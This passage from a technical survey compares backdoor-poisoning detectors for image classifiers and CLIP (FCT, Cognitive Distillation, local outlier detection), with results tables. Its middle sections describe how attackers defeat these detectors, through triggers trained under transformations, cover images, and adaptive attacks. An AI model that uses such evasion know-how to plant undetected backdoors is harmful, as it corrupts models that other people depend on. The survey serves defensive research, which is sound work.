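The defender ranks all training images by score. The lowest 20% form the clean group, the highest 5% form the poisoned group, and the remaining 75% are uncertain. For CIFAR-10, this always gives 10,000 clean, 2,500 poisoned and 37,500 uncertain images, even if the dataset contains no poison.

The main experiments use a nominal poisoning rate of 10%. For most dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10, this means 4,500 images, or 10% of those outside the target class. For clean-label attacks, it means 500, or 10% of the target class. Deleting the poisoned group would therefore leave at least 2,000 poisoned images in the training data for these dirty-label attacks and remove at least 2,000 clean images for clean-label attacks.

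The groups can still be very pure. Chen, Wu and Wang tried all 36 ordered pairs of six transformations: rotating, shifting, flipping, cropping, blurring and erasing a random rectangle. With the BadNets and Blend triggers, most pairs gave a precision of 100% for both the clean and the poisoned group. The figure for the clean group is rounded, so about five of its 10,000 images could still be poisoned.

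Results varied by network. On BadNets, the precision of the poisoned group was 100% with ResNet-18 and VGG-19, but 21.1% with DenseNet-161 and 9.0% with ResNet-50. Since 9% of the dataset was poisoned, random selection would have done as well as ResNet-50. The clean group was at least 99.9% clean with all four networks, so low scores still identified clean samples reliably. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and DenseNet-161 has 8,832, while the other two networks have 512 each. The researchers suspect that Euclidean distance works poorly in so many dimensions.

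### D-ST and D-BR

After grouping, most samples still haven't been identified as clean or poisoned, so the defender can't just delete one group and retrain. The paper offers two training procedures that use the groups differently.

**D-ST** (distinguishment and secure training) trains a new model from scratch. It first trains the feature extractor for 200 epochs with contrastive learning, which gives similar features to two altered copies of the same image and, in the clean group, to images with the same label. This stage ignores the labels of the other two groups, so poisoned images in the uncertain group can't cause the extractor to link the trigger to the target class. D-ST then trains the classifier on the clean group, with a small penalty for predicting the given labels of the poisoned group.

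**D-BR** (distinguishment and backdoor removal) trains an ordinary model on all the data, which gives it the backdoor, and then repairs it. In each of 20 rounds, it spends one epoch making the model worse at predicting the labels of the poisoned group and one epoch training on the clean group. Each round processes 12,500 images, so the whole repair takes about as much compute as five epochs on the full dataset. D-ST takes more compute because its contrastive loss compares pairs of images within the clean group.

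The table gives attack success rates and accuracy on clean images. The "before" columns are for the backdoored model that D-BR repairs. All-to-all BadNets relabels each poisoned image as the next class, SIG adds a wave pattern to correctly labelled images, and "label-consistent" is the clean-label attack from 2019.

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy before | Attack success before | Accuracy, D-ST | Attack success, D-ST | Accuracy, D-BR | Attack success, D-BR |
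|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 91.6% | 100% | 92.8% | 0.0% | 92.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all BadNets | 92.8% | 88.0% | 89.2% | 2.1% | 92.6% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan patch | 91.9% | 100% | 93.7% | 0.0% | 92.2% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend (signal pattern) | 92.1% | 100% | 93.6% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend (Hello Kitty) | 92.7% | 100% | 91.8% | 0.0% | 92.1% | 0.1% |
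| CIFAR-10, SIG | 92.9% | 99.7% | 90.1% | 0.0% | 92.7% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 93.2% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 6.4% | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 71.2% | 99.1% | 68.4% | 0.1% | 72.6% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-100, Trojan patch | 75.8% | 100% | 68.0% | 0.1% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, Blend (signal pattern) | 75.5% | 100% | 67.6% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, Blend (Hello Kitty) | 75.2% | 100% | 67.1% | 0.0% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
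| ImageNet subset, BadNets | 84.7% | 95.8% | Not tested | Not tested | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet subset, Blend (signal pattern) | 84.4% | 97.6% | Not tested | Not tested | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet subset, Blend (Hello Kitty) | 85.5% | 99.7% | Not tested | Not tested | 84.3% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet subset, ISSBA | 85.2% | 99.6% | Not tested | Not tested | 83.8% | 0.1% |

D-BR removes every backdoor in the table with little loss of accuracy. D-ST loses more accuracy on CIFAR-100, where its classifier learns from a clean group averaging only about 100 images per class.

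These results are weaker evidence of accurate detection than they seem. With ResNet-50, D-BR cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0%, with a 2.4 percentage point drop in accuracy, even though only 9% of the samples in its poisoned group were actually poisoned. This is probably because training on the clean group restores the accuracy the model lost on ordinary images but not its response to the trigger. D-BR can therefore tolerate many clean samples in the poisoned group, as long as the clean group is nearly free of poison.

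The choice of score still matters. When D-BR used the score from Spectral Signatures instead of FCT, the attack success rate stayed above the clean accuracy for three of four attacks. With FCT, the attack success rate was below 0.5% for all four.

The defence was somewhat weaker at lower poisoning rates. At a nominal rate of 5%, the BadNets attack still succeeded 4.2% of the time after D-BR and 9.4% after D-ST. The original experiments didn't include rates below 5%.

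### Labels in training and labels in the score

The formula for Δ contains no class label, so FCT needs no labels once the scoring network is trained. The method also needs no verified set. But the scoring network is a classifier that learns the link between trigger and target class from the labels in the poisoned dataset. The fine-tuning step also needs labels to calculate each class's average features. BackdoorBench's *defense.d_st*, a public implementation of D-ST, includes this step before scoring.

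The method is designed to work when some labels are wrong. However, D-ST and D-BR rely on the labels in the clean group, so the final model would be trained on any ordinary labelling errors there.

The defender doesn't need to know the target class or the exact poisoning rate, but the group sizes have to suit the data. When Chen, Wu and Wang enlarged the clean group to 80%, attack success rates rose, probably because poisoned samples got into it. Enlarging the poisoned group to as much as 20% lowered accuracy.

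### How stable predictions and unstable features fit together

The type of alteration mostly explains the apparent contradiction, because the same backdoor can survive brightening but fail when its trigger moves. SCALE-UP brightens the image and STRIP lays another picture over it, while FCT rotates and shifts it. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) tested position and brightness separately on CIFAR-10 models whose trigger was a 3 × 3 black-and-grey square. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also cut the rate sharply, but brightening them had no effect.

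Poisoned samples also lose their stable predictions when blending interferes with the trigger. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports that STRIP reached an AUROC of 97.9% against the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 training data, but only 51.6% to 58.5% against three triggers that restyle the whole image. For object detectors, *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) combines both signs in one score, which treats an image as more suspicious if its detections vary little when the background changes or vary a lot under local changes at random positions.

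The choice between features and predictions matters less. Features can move a long way without crossing the boundary between two classes, so a transformation could change the features but not the prediction. However, transformations that damage the trigger change the prediction too. Flipping the image left to right cut the success rate of Li and colleagues' BadNets attack from 100% to about 1%. In *REFINE* (2025), stronger transformations moved the features further and also reduced attack success.

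Timing is the least certain part of the explanation. FCT scores images after about twelve epochs, while STRIP and the scaling tests normally use fully trained models. The ablations in the FCT paper vary the transformations, group sizes, poisoning rates and networks, but not the length of training before scoring. Augmentation may matter more than the number of epochs. Random shifts during training put the trigger in many positions, and the network may learn to recognise it in all of them, which would weaken the signal.

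The cause is also a conjecture. Chen, Wu and Wang propose that the network overfits the trigger because triggers vary less than the objects in the images. They regard the movement of the features after rotation as verification, but it shows only that the features depend on the trigger's original form, not why. In Guo and colleagues' theorem about SCALE-UP, overfitting to poisoned samples is also a condition for stable predictions. Overfitting could produce both the stable predictions and the feature movement if the network responds strongly to the exact trigger and weakly to a displaced one.

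DFST, the style attack, fits this account poorly. Rotating and shifting an image leaves its style largely intact, yet FCT was the best detector of DFST in the comparison by Pal and colleagues.

### Triggers that survive the transformation

If the trigger still works after the transformation, a poisoned image's features should stay in the poisoned cluster and its score should be low. This is worse than an ordinary missed detection because an image with a low enough score enters the clean group, where D-ST and D-BR train on it with the attacker's label.

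Some triggers happen to be unaffected by a transformation. Li and colleagues found that flipping did not weaken a label-consistent attack with a symmetrical trigger, which succeeded 95.6% of the time before the flip and 95.7% after it. The defender can also choose transformations that leave the trigger intact. Flipping twice restores the original image, and FCT's poisoned group had extremely low precision with this pair. Pairs that ended with random erasing also did somewhat worse, probably because the erased rectangle often missed the trigger.

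An attacker can create this resistance by transforming the poisoned images before training. Li and colleagues randomly flipped their poisoned images, shrank them by up to four pixels and padded them back to full size. The table shows how often the BadNets trigger then worked on test images for one of the two network types they used.

| Change to the test image | Ordinary BadNets | BadNets trained with transformed triggers |
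|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Flip | 1.1% | 100% |
| Shrink by four pixels and pad | 1.6% | 100% |

In these tests, 25% of the training data was poisoned, so the results don't show whether the technique works at low poisoning rates. None of the eight attacks in the FCT paper uses this technique. A defender who has the dataset can respond with a transformation the attacker didn't anticipate, such as a large rotation, but can't know which transformations the attacker used.

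Attackers can also make the features depend less on the trigger. *LFPD* (Guo, Demontis and colleagues, 2024) tested FCT on three attacks that add "cover" images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network then has to use more than the trigger to predict the target class, so damaging the trigger should move the features less. The attacks poisoned 0.3% of CIFAR-10 (150 images) and used another 150 images as cover.

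FCT's AUROC was close to or below 50% for all three attacks. The table uses the threshold with the largest gap between true and false positive rates, but a real defender couldn't identify that threshold.

| Attack | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy before unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaCT, whose trigger works only on cars | 100% | 91.7% | 93.7% | 8.9% |
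| Adaptive-Blend | 85.3% | 80.6% | 93.7% | 22.5% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 28.6% | 24.7% | 92.7% | 74.9% |

The loss of accuracy overstates the harm D-BR would do, because Guo, Demontis and colleagues unlearned every flagged image, while D-BR unlearns only the top 5%. They also used EfficientNetV2, which the original paper didn't test, so the attacks may not be the only reason for the failure. But using smaller groups doesn't help when the ranking is no better than chance, because about 30 of the 150 poisoned images would end up in the clean group.

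## Cognitive Distillation: the smallest part of an image that preserves the output

STRIP, the scaling tests and FCT change an image or a model and measure how far the output or the features move. Cognitive Distillation (CD) instead holds the output fixed and searches for the smallest part of the image that preserves it. This part should be large for an ordinary photograph, because a model needs much of a horse to recognise one, but small for a poisoned image, because the trigger alone is enough to produce the output. Huang and colleagues, who introduced CD in 2023, use the size of this part as the detection score.

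### The mask objective

CD learns a mask m for each image x. The mask gives every pixel a value between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep), which applies to all three colour channels. A random colour δ fills in whatever the mask removes, so the distilled image is

x′ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ δ.

The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent looks for the mask that minimises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β TV(m),

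where f is the model's output.

- **Output difference, ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁:** the sum of the absolute differences between the outputs for the original and the distilled image. It grows when the mask removes something the model relies on.
- **Mask size, α‖m‖₁:** the sum of all the mask values, multiplied by a constant. It makes every kept pixel cost something.
- **Smoothness, β TV(m):** the total variation of the mask, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values. It favours connected regions over scattered dots.

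On a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image, the mask size ranges from 0 to 1,024. A mask that keeps only a 3 × 3 patch has size 9, and one that keeps a 16 × 16 object has size 256. With the CIFAR-10 setting of α = 0.01, their size penalties are 0.09 and 2.56. The larger mask's extra penalty is therefore justified only if the smaller mask would change the output by about 2.5 more.

CD picks a new random colour for removed pixels at every step, so that no pixel can match its replacement throughout the search. If the colour were fixed, removing a pixel that already had that colour would change nothing, so the size penalty would always delete it. In an early version that used black, the masks for a black-and-white patch trigger marked only the white squares, and the masks for clean images left out the dark parts of horses and peacocks.

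The output f can be either the logits (CD-L) or the deep features (CD-F). The logits are the scores that the last layer gives to the classes before the model converts them into probabilities. Matching them is stricter than keeping the predicted class, since the scores of the other classes must stay the same too, but for CIFAR-10 it means matching only ten numbers, while CD-F has to match hundreds. Some of those features may describe the object in a poisoned image even though the trigger decides the class, in which case the mask must keep part of the object as well. That would explain why CD-L detected every attack on CIFAR-10 better than CD-F did, although Huang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

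MSPC, the scaling test with a learned mask, fits one mask to the whole dataset, while CD fits one to each image. CD therefore allows a trigger's position or shape to vary between images, but it needs a separate optimisation for every sample.

### Small masks for image-wide triggers

A model predictably needs only a small region when the trigger is a small patch, but many attacks alter every pixel by warping the image, adding a wave or applying a colour filter. Huang and colleagues examined the masks for eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 5% of the dataset poisoned. Three of the attacks used patches or a few scattered pixels, and the masks picked out the key parts of those triggers. The other eight changed the whole image, yet their masks were also small, made up of scattered pixels that often lay away from the main object. The mask for a clean image covered the object.

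The proposed reason is that the link between a trigger and the target class is much simpler than the link between a natural object and its class. The model only has to learn the easiest clue in the trigger pattern, not all of it.

To check this, Huang and colleagues kept the poisoned pixels only where the mask value exceeded 0.05, restored the original clean pixels everywhere else, and trained new models on the resulting images. For the eight image-wide attacks, this reduced the trigger from the whole image to about 40% of it. The test images still carried the full trigger. The attack success rates hardly fell, and for three attacks they rose slightly.

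A trigger covering 40% of an image isn't small, but the 0.05 cut-off exaggerates its extent. A pixel with a mask value of 0.06 counts fully towards the 40% but adds only 0.06 to the mask size that CD uses as its score.

The experiment shows that part of an image-wide trigger is enough to plant the backdoor. It is weaker evidence that the masks find the part that matters, because the paper reports no comparison with a random 40% of each trigger. A mask also identifies a part of the image that is sufficient for the output, which may not be the part the model normally uses. If a wave pattern repeats across the image, several separate pieces of it might each be enough, and the optimisation would return just one. This doesn't affect detection, because the score depends only on the mask's size.

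### The twelve-attack comparison

The main experiments cover 12 attacks, six network architectures and three datasets, with 5% of each dataset poisoned. They test 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 with five architectures, only BadNets on the GTSRB traffic signs with the same five, and BadNets and ISSBA on a 200-class subset of ImageNet with two. Of the 64 models, 55 were trained on CIFAR-10. No model was trained with data augmentation, which can weaken attacks.

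Two of the baselines use signals other than clusters or perturbations. ABL, from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021), treats the samples with the lowest loss early in training as suspicious, because networks learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones. Frequency, from *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021), trains a separate classifier on clean and artificially altered images to recognise the abrupt changes between pixels that many triggers introduce. It doesn't use the backdoored model.

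The table gives averages for the training data. The last column, calculated from the detailed results, covers only the eleven ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Average AUPRC | Average AUROC, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-L | 96.45% | 76.78% | 99.1% |
| CD-F | 92.66% | 61.60% | 95.6% |
| Frequency | 84.62% | Not given | Does not use the network |
| ABL | 83.61% | 36.35% | 82.6% |
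| Activation Clustering | 82.60% | 51.96% | 95.4% |
| STRIP | 78.61% | 32.88% | 79.9% |
| Spectral Signatures | 63.83% | 25.52% | 92.3% |

Frequency's average covers only CIFAR-10, because its classifier had been trained on GTSRB and couldn't process the larger ImageNet images. CD-L averages 95.6% on the same eleven attacks, so it leads Frequency by about 11 percentage points whether its average covers CIFAR-10 alone or all datasets.

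The results by attack show where that lead comes from. Five of the triggers have not come up before. Dynamic changes a few pixels in a different place on each image, and Trojan is a watermark patch. FC adds optimised noise, Nashville is an Instagram filter, and Smooth is a pattern that Zeng and colleagues designed to avoid abrupt changes between pixels.

| Dataset and attack | CD-L | CD-F | Frequency | ABL | Activation Clustering | STRIP | Spectral Signatures |
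|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 94.0% | 88.9% | 92.3% | 85.6% | 77.6% | 97.9% | 62.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 93.5% | 92.3% | 80.7% | 88.2% | 76.2% | 84.6% | 51.6% |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 98.8% | 93.5% | 98.9% | 90.9% | 70.1% | 97.3% | 40.8% |
| CIFAR-10, DFST | 89.0% | 82.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 80.5% | 58.1% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Dynamic | 98.0% | 94.9% | 97.8% | 88.0% | 77.8% | 91.5% | 66.5% |
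| CIFAR-10, FC | 99.2% | 94.5% | 98.7% | 86.6% | 84.0% | 79.8% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10, SIG | 96.9% | 96.1% | 63.0% | 97.4% | 84.4% | 81.7% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Smooth | 91.1% | 82.1% | 51.3% | 79.5% | 82.1% | 58.5% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Nashville | 98.1% | 95.3% | 70.5% | 76.1% | 89.3% | 51.6% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan | 96.9% | 91.2% | 93.8% | 86.0% | 69.6% | 91.9% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 95.7% | 86.6% | 96.3% | 56.7% | 71.0% | 85.0% | 71.6% |
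| GTSRB, BadNets | 99.3% | 99.6% | Not tested | 67.8% | 98.2% | 57.3% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet subset, BadNets | 100% | 100% | Not tested | 83.4% | 95.8% | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| ImageNet subset, ISSBA | 100% | 100% | Not tested | 97.0% | 100% | 70.4% | 42.2% |

At least one other detector beats CD-L on five of the eleven CIFAR-10 attacks, though on four of them by less than one percentage point. CD-L is more consistent than the baselines, with a lowest average of 89.0%, while every baseline drops to 70% or less on at least one attack. The Frequency detector performs at chance on Smooth, as expected from how that trigger was made. CD-L scores between 89.0% and 98.1% on the three restyling triggers that defeat STRIP (DFST, Nashville and Smooth).

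STRIP's 57.3% on GTSRB is odd, because Gao and colleagues had reported near-perfect detection on the same traffic signs. Huang and colleagues took STRIP's overlays from the untrusted training data instead of from verified images, but they found that this made little difference, so it probably doesn't explain the low score.

Detectors that sort samples by class can achieve high scores on ImageNet more easily than the results suggest. The subset has 100,000 images in 200 classes, or 500 per class on average, so poisoning 5% of the dataset means poisoning 5,000 images. If they all carry the label of one class, they outnumber its clean images ten to one, and a detector could reach an AUROC above 99% by flagging the entire class as poisoned. Poisoned images should also be in the majority in an average-sized GTSRB class. Activation Clustering's three highest scores are all on these two datasets.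 CD doesn't use classes, so it doesn't benefit directly from this imbalance.

Huang and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 from 1% to 10% of the dataset. CD's accuracy held steady except for a slight decline above 5% for Blend, DFST, Smooth and WaNet. ABL, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures were much more sensitive to the rate. Even the lowest rate, 1%, means 500 poisoned images, twice as many as in the weaker attacks of Tran and colleagues.

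They also used the mask sizes to repair backdoored models. Like D-BR, which uses FCT scores, they made each model worse at predicting the labels of the most suspicious samples (2.5% of the data) while continuing to train it on the least suspicious 70%. After five epochs, the models that used CD-L had the lowest average attack success rate, followed by those that used CD-F. The suspicious group could hold at most half of the poisoned images, but a small group can be enough. When Li and colleagues tested ABL, unlearning 1% of the data worked even with 50% of the dataset poisoned.

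Yang and colleagues left CD out of the eight baselines in their 2026 comparison, so their tests give no newer score for it.

### Why Spectral Signatures came last

Huang and colleagues attribute the 63.83% to Spectral Signatures' reliance on knowing the target class. The method ranks samples within a class, so a defender who doesn't know which class the attacker chose has to combine rankings from all classes, including the clean ones.

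The unknown target class can't be the whole explanation, because it was unknown for every network and the results still differed widely between them. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures had an AUROC of 99.5% with ResNet-18, 99.6% with PreActResNet-101 and 21.4% with VGG-16. With ResNet-18, it averaged 92.3% over the eleven attacks, including only 39.2% on the label-consistent one. The method seems to depend heavily on whether the network represents the poison along a high-variance direction, a weakness that led Hayase and colleagues to develop SPECTRE.

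Averaging over architectures is also a harsh way to judge a detector of training data, since the defender can pick any architecture for the scoring model. With ResNet-18, CD-L's lead over Activation Clustering shrinks from 14 percentage points to four. But a defender who can't tell which samples are poisoned has no easy way to find out which network suits a particular detector, so a method that works with most networks is useful.

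### Precision and the choice of network

CD-L's average AUPRC, 76.78%, is far lower than its AUROC. Differences in averaging explain very little of the gap. The paper weights the 14 pairs of dataset and attack equally for AUROC, but weights the 64 models equally for AUPRC. Averaged over the models, the AUROC is still 96.1%.

The rest comes from poisoned samples being rare, with 19 clean samples for each one. WaNet with ResNet-18 is a clear example, with an AUROC of 95.7% but an AUPRC of 37.0%. CD-L is still well ahead of the baselines on AUPRC. The next best method, Activation Clustering, averages 51.96%, and random scoring would give 5%.

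The averages also hide some failures. The table gives CD-L's results against BadNets on CIFAR-10, an attack that succeeded 100% of the time on all five networks. The last two columns are for new test images, with the threshold set one standard deviation below the mean score of verified images.

| Network | AUROC, training data | AUPRC, training data | True positive rate, test images | False positive rate, test images |
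|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.98% | 99.92% | 100% | 11.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.73% | 97.18% | 99.8% | 15.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 96.34% | 67.80% | 94.6% | 15.5% |
| PreActResNet-101 | 74.10% | 12.78% | 44.0% | 14.7% |

With PreActResNet-101, CD-L is only moderately better than guessing and misses more than half of the poisoned test images. The backdoor was detectable by other means, since STRIP had an AUROC of 98.7% on the same model. CD-L also had its lowest score on this network for six of the other ten attacks on CIFAR-10. But it had a perfect AUROC with the same architecture on GTSRB, so the architecture alone can't explain the failure. Huang and colleagues don't offer an explanation. CD-L's lowest AUROC overall was 73.7%, for GoogLeNet with the Blend trigger, where its AUPRC was 9.3%.

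The threshold matters even when the ranking is perfect. With ResNet-18, the threshold in the table catches every poisoned test image but also flags 14.5% of the clean ones. If 5% of the images are poisoned, only about 27% of the flagged images carry a trigger. False positive rates like these follow from setting the threshold one standard deviation below the mean, since about 16% of a normal distribution lies below that point. A stricter threshold would have done better here, but the right setting depends on how far apart the two groups are, which a defender can't measure without knowing some of the poisoned samples.

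### Five million optimisation steps

CD fits each mask in 100 steps, and each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is 5 million forward and 5 million backward passes. STRIP with 100 blends needs as many forward passes but no backward ones.

Huang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models for 60 epochs, which takes 3 million passes in each direction. Scoring the dataset takes more passes than training the model that scores it, although a mask step can take less compute than a training step because it doesn't need gradients for the weights. On the ImageNet subset, where they trained for 200 epochs, scoring takes half as many passes as training.

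The computation CD needs grows in proportion to the number of images and doesn't depend on the number of classes. That is an advantage over Neural Cleanse, an older method that searches for a possible trigger for each class in turn. The masks are independent, so a defender can also compute them in parallel on many processors. Running time is still a serious obstacle for web-scale data. Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on one captioned web dataset, CD took 11.2 hours while local outlier detection took 15 minutes, and CD did no better than chance against a clean-label attack on a ResNet-50 encoder.

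### Where labels and verified images come in

The mask objective doesn't use class labels. CD compares the model's output for an image with its output for part of the same image, whatever class the model predicts. In *Code for ICLR 2023 Paper "Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image"*, the function that extracts the masks takes only a model and a batch of images. A wrong label on a clean image therefore can't directly affect the image's score, although it can in detectors that group samples by label.

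But the model, as with FCT, is a classifier trained on the labels in the poisoned dataset. So CD needs class labels for training, unless other supervision, such as captions, replaces them. The labels don't have to be correct, and the scoring step doesn't use them.

The threshold is a separate question. For training data, Huang and colleagues suggest flagging samples whose masks are much smaller than the mean or median, which requires no verified images. They don't say how much smaller, and the AUROC and AUPRC figures avoid the issue because they cover all thresholds. For inputs to a finished model, they assume a small verified set and put the threshold at

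t = μ − γσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the mask sizes for the verified images and γ sets the sensitivity. The test results above use γ = 1 and verified images amounting to 1% of the clean training set, or roughly 500 for CIFAR-10.

The user must also choose α and β. Detection on CIFAR-10 was stable for α between 0.005 and 0.05, and β made little difference. The ImageNet experiments used an α ten times smaller than the one used for CIFAR-10. For a new dataset, the suggested approach is to produce masks for a few images and check by eye that they cover the main object.

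### Small masks without an attacker

A small mask means the model needs little of the image to reach its output. Planted triggers have this effect, but coincidences in honest data can too. Huang and colleagues showed this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 yes-or-no attributes such as hair colour, beard and gender. They trained a classifier for each attribute on top of a shared network, then picked the 0.5% of images with the smallest masks for each attribute.

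If a classifier for attribute i relies on attribute j as a shortcut, attribute j should be unusually common in that group. The paper measures this with the score

s(j, i) = (Pᵢⱼ − Pⱼ) / max(Pⱼ, 1 − Pⱼ),

where Pⱼ is the share of all images with attribute j and Pᵢⱼ is its share among the images with the smallest masks. Suppose that 15% of all faces have blond hair, but 90% of the selected ones do. The score is then (0.90 − 0.15)/0.85, or about 0.88. A score near 1 marks a strong association, and a negative score means that the attribute is rarer than usual in the group.

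For the gender classifier, blond hair and heavy makeup scored highest, and earlier research had identified both as shortcuts in CelebA. Brown and black hair had negative scores. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that gender is harder to predict for people with those hair colours. The negative scores may also be a side effect, because a group that is mostly blond contains few people with other hair colours.

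The study shows that CD can help find biases in a dataset, but the same result makes it less reliable for detecting backdoors. These images had the smallest masks in the collection, although no attacker had touched them. Mask size can't distinguish a planted cue from an accidental one. The false alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly. A defender who deleted the images with the smallest masks from CelebA would remove a disproportionate number of blond people, which could change what the next model learns about hair colour and gender. How often this happens in practice is unknown, because the study contains no poisoned images and the main experiments don't examine which clean images caused the false alarms.

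Huang and colleagues recommend inspecting images that have small masks, even when nobody suspects an attack. The masks show a reviewer where the decisive pixels are, and the same odd patch marked in many images is stronger evidence of a backdoor than the score alone.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Huang and colleagues also tested CD against attackers who know how it works and design their poison around it. These attackers could reduce CD's accuracy, but only by making the trigger much easier to see or by accepting a lower attack success rate. When an attack barely worked, both CD and STRIP became less accurate, which is unsurprising because both depend on the model's response to the trigger.

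Even an attacker who also controlled the training process didn't defeat the detector in general. The AUROC stayed above 80% for five of the eleven attacks tested. The masks grew for the three restyling triggers, but those attacks then tended to succeed no more than 40% of the time.

All these tests used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the combination on which CD-L averages 99.1%, so they provide little evidence about attacks on a network such as PreActResNet-101, where detection was already unreliable. The need for a more visible trigger protects a dataset only if people look through it, and nobody looks through most of the images in a collection of several hundred million.

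## Local outlier detection: image-text data with no class labels

Local outlier detection compares an image's features with those of other images in a small random sample and treats the image as suspicious if its nearest neighbours are unusually far away. Huang, Erfani and colleagues proposed it in 2025 for finding backdoor samples in the training data of CLIP. Cognitive Distillation can also score images without class labels, but it takes a hundred optimisation steps per image, while local outlier detection takes a single pass through the model. Earlier defences for CLIP mostly left the poisoned samples in the data and changed the training to limit the damage.

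### Captions instead of classes

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on pairs of images and captions. Each encoder turns its input into a vector of length 1. For a batch of N pairs with image vectors uᵢ and caption vectors vᵢ, training minimises

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [log(exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ)) + log(exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ·vᵢ/τ))].

The first part of the loss is small when each image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second part is small when each caption is closer to its own image than to the other images. Training also adjusts τ, which controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

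A user can then classify an image by comparing it with one caption per possible class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest caption. Users define the classes only at this step, and each user can choose different ones. A successful backdoor makes the image encoder place any image with the trigger close to captions that name the target.

Activation Clustering and the spectral methods therefore have no classes to search. Sorting the images by caption would mostly give groups too small to analyse. The defender could use the trained model to sort the images into classes, but the list of classes would have to include the attacker's target, which can be anything a caption can describe.

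Treating the whole dataset as one class doesn't solve the problem either. A poisoning rate of 0.01% can be enough for a CLIP backdoor. At that rate, the condition Tran and colleagues proved for Spectral Signatures requires the poisoned features to lie about 245 standard deviations from the clean ones. The condition is conservative, but such rare poison adds very little to the variance of a large and varied dataset.

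### Isolated in a random batch

Huang, Erfani and colleagues found that poisoned images have much sparser neighbourhoods in CLIP's feature space than clean images do. This is surprising at first, because a trigger tends to make poisoned images cluster together. In the full dataset, a poisoned image could therefore have many close neighbours that are also poisoned.

Random sampling breaks up the cluster of poisoned images. If 230 of 2.3 million images carry the trigger, a batch of 1,024 contains 0.1 of them on average. When a poisoned image appears, there is about a 90% chance that it is the only one in its batch. Its nearest neighbours are then clean images, which are far away because the trigger has moved the poisoned image's features out of the region where natural images lie. A clean photograph of a dog usually has pictures of other animals near it, even in a batch this small.

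### k-distance, SLOF and DAO

The simplest score is the k-distance, dₖ(x), which is the distance from the features of image x to those of its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch. It is large for isolated images, but also for harmless images in sparse regions.

SLOF (simplified local outlier factor) corrects for this by comparing an image's k-distance with those of its neighbours:

SLOF(x) = (1/k) Σₒ dₖ(x)/dₖ(o),

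where o runs over the k nearest neighbours of x. A score near 1 means that the image is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a high score means that it is much more isolated.

Suppose a batch contains four clean images and one poisoned image, P, and a single number describes each image's features. The table gives the scores for k = 2.

| Image | Position | Two nearest neighbours | k-distance | SLOF |
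|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B, C | 2 | 2.00 |
| B | 1 | A, C | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 2 | B, D | 1 | 0.75 |
| D | 3 | C, B | 2 | 2.00 |
| P | 9 | D, C | 7 | 5.25 |

P has a k-distance of 7 and its nearest neighbours have k-distances of 2 and 1, so its SLOF is (7/2 + 7/1)/2 = 5.25. P also stands out by k-distance alone. However, if the batch contained a long row of clean images spaced 7 apart, most of them would have the same k-distance as P, but their SLOF would be about 1.

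DAO (dimensionality-aware outlier detection) also takes account of the number of directions in which the features vary locally. In a region with ten such directions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. An image with twice its neighbour's k-distance therefore lies in a region about a thousand times less dense, but SLOF counts the difference as a factor of 2. DAO raises each ratio to the power of the local dimension:

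DAO(x) = (1/k) Σₒ (dₖ(x)/dₖ(o))^LID(o).

LID stands for local intrinsic dimensionality. The usual estimate comes from the distances d₁ to dₖ between o and its own neighbours:

LID(o) = −k / Σᵢ ln(dᵢ(o)/dₖ(o)).

If most of the neighbours are almost as far away as the k-th one, the logarithms are close to zero and the estimated dimension is high. This happens in a high-dimensional ball because most of its volume is near the surface.

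### Scoring 2.3 million images

The procedure follows the usual pattern of training, scoring, removing and retraining:

1. Train CLIP on the untrusted pairs.
2. Shuffle the images and divide them into batches of 1,024.
3. Run each batch through the image encoder and calculate the distances between its images.
4. Score each image using its 16 nearest neighbours in the batch.
5. Remove the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

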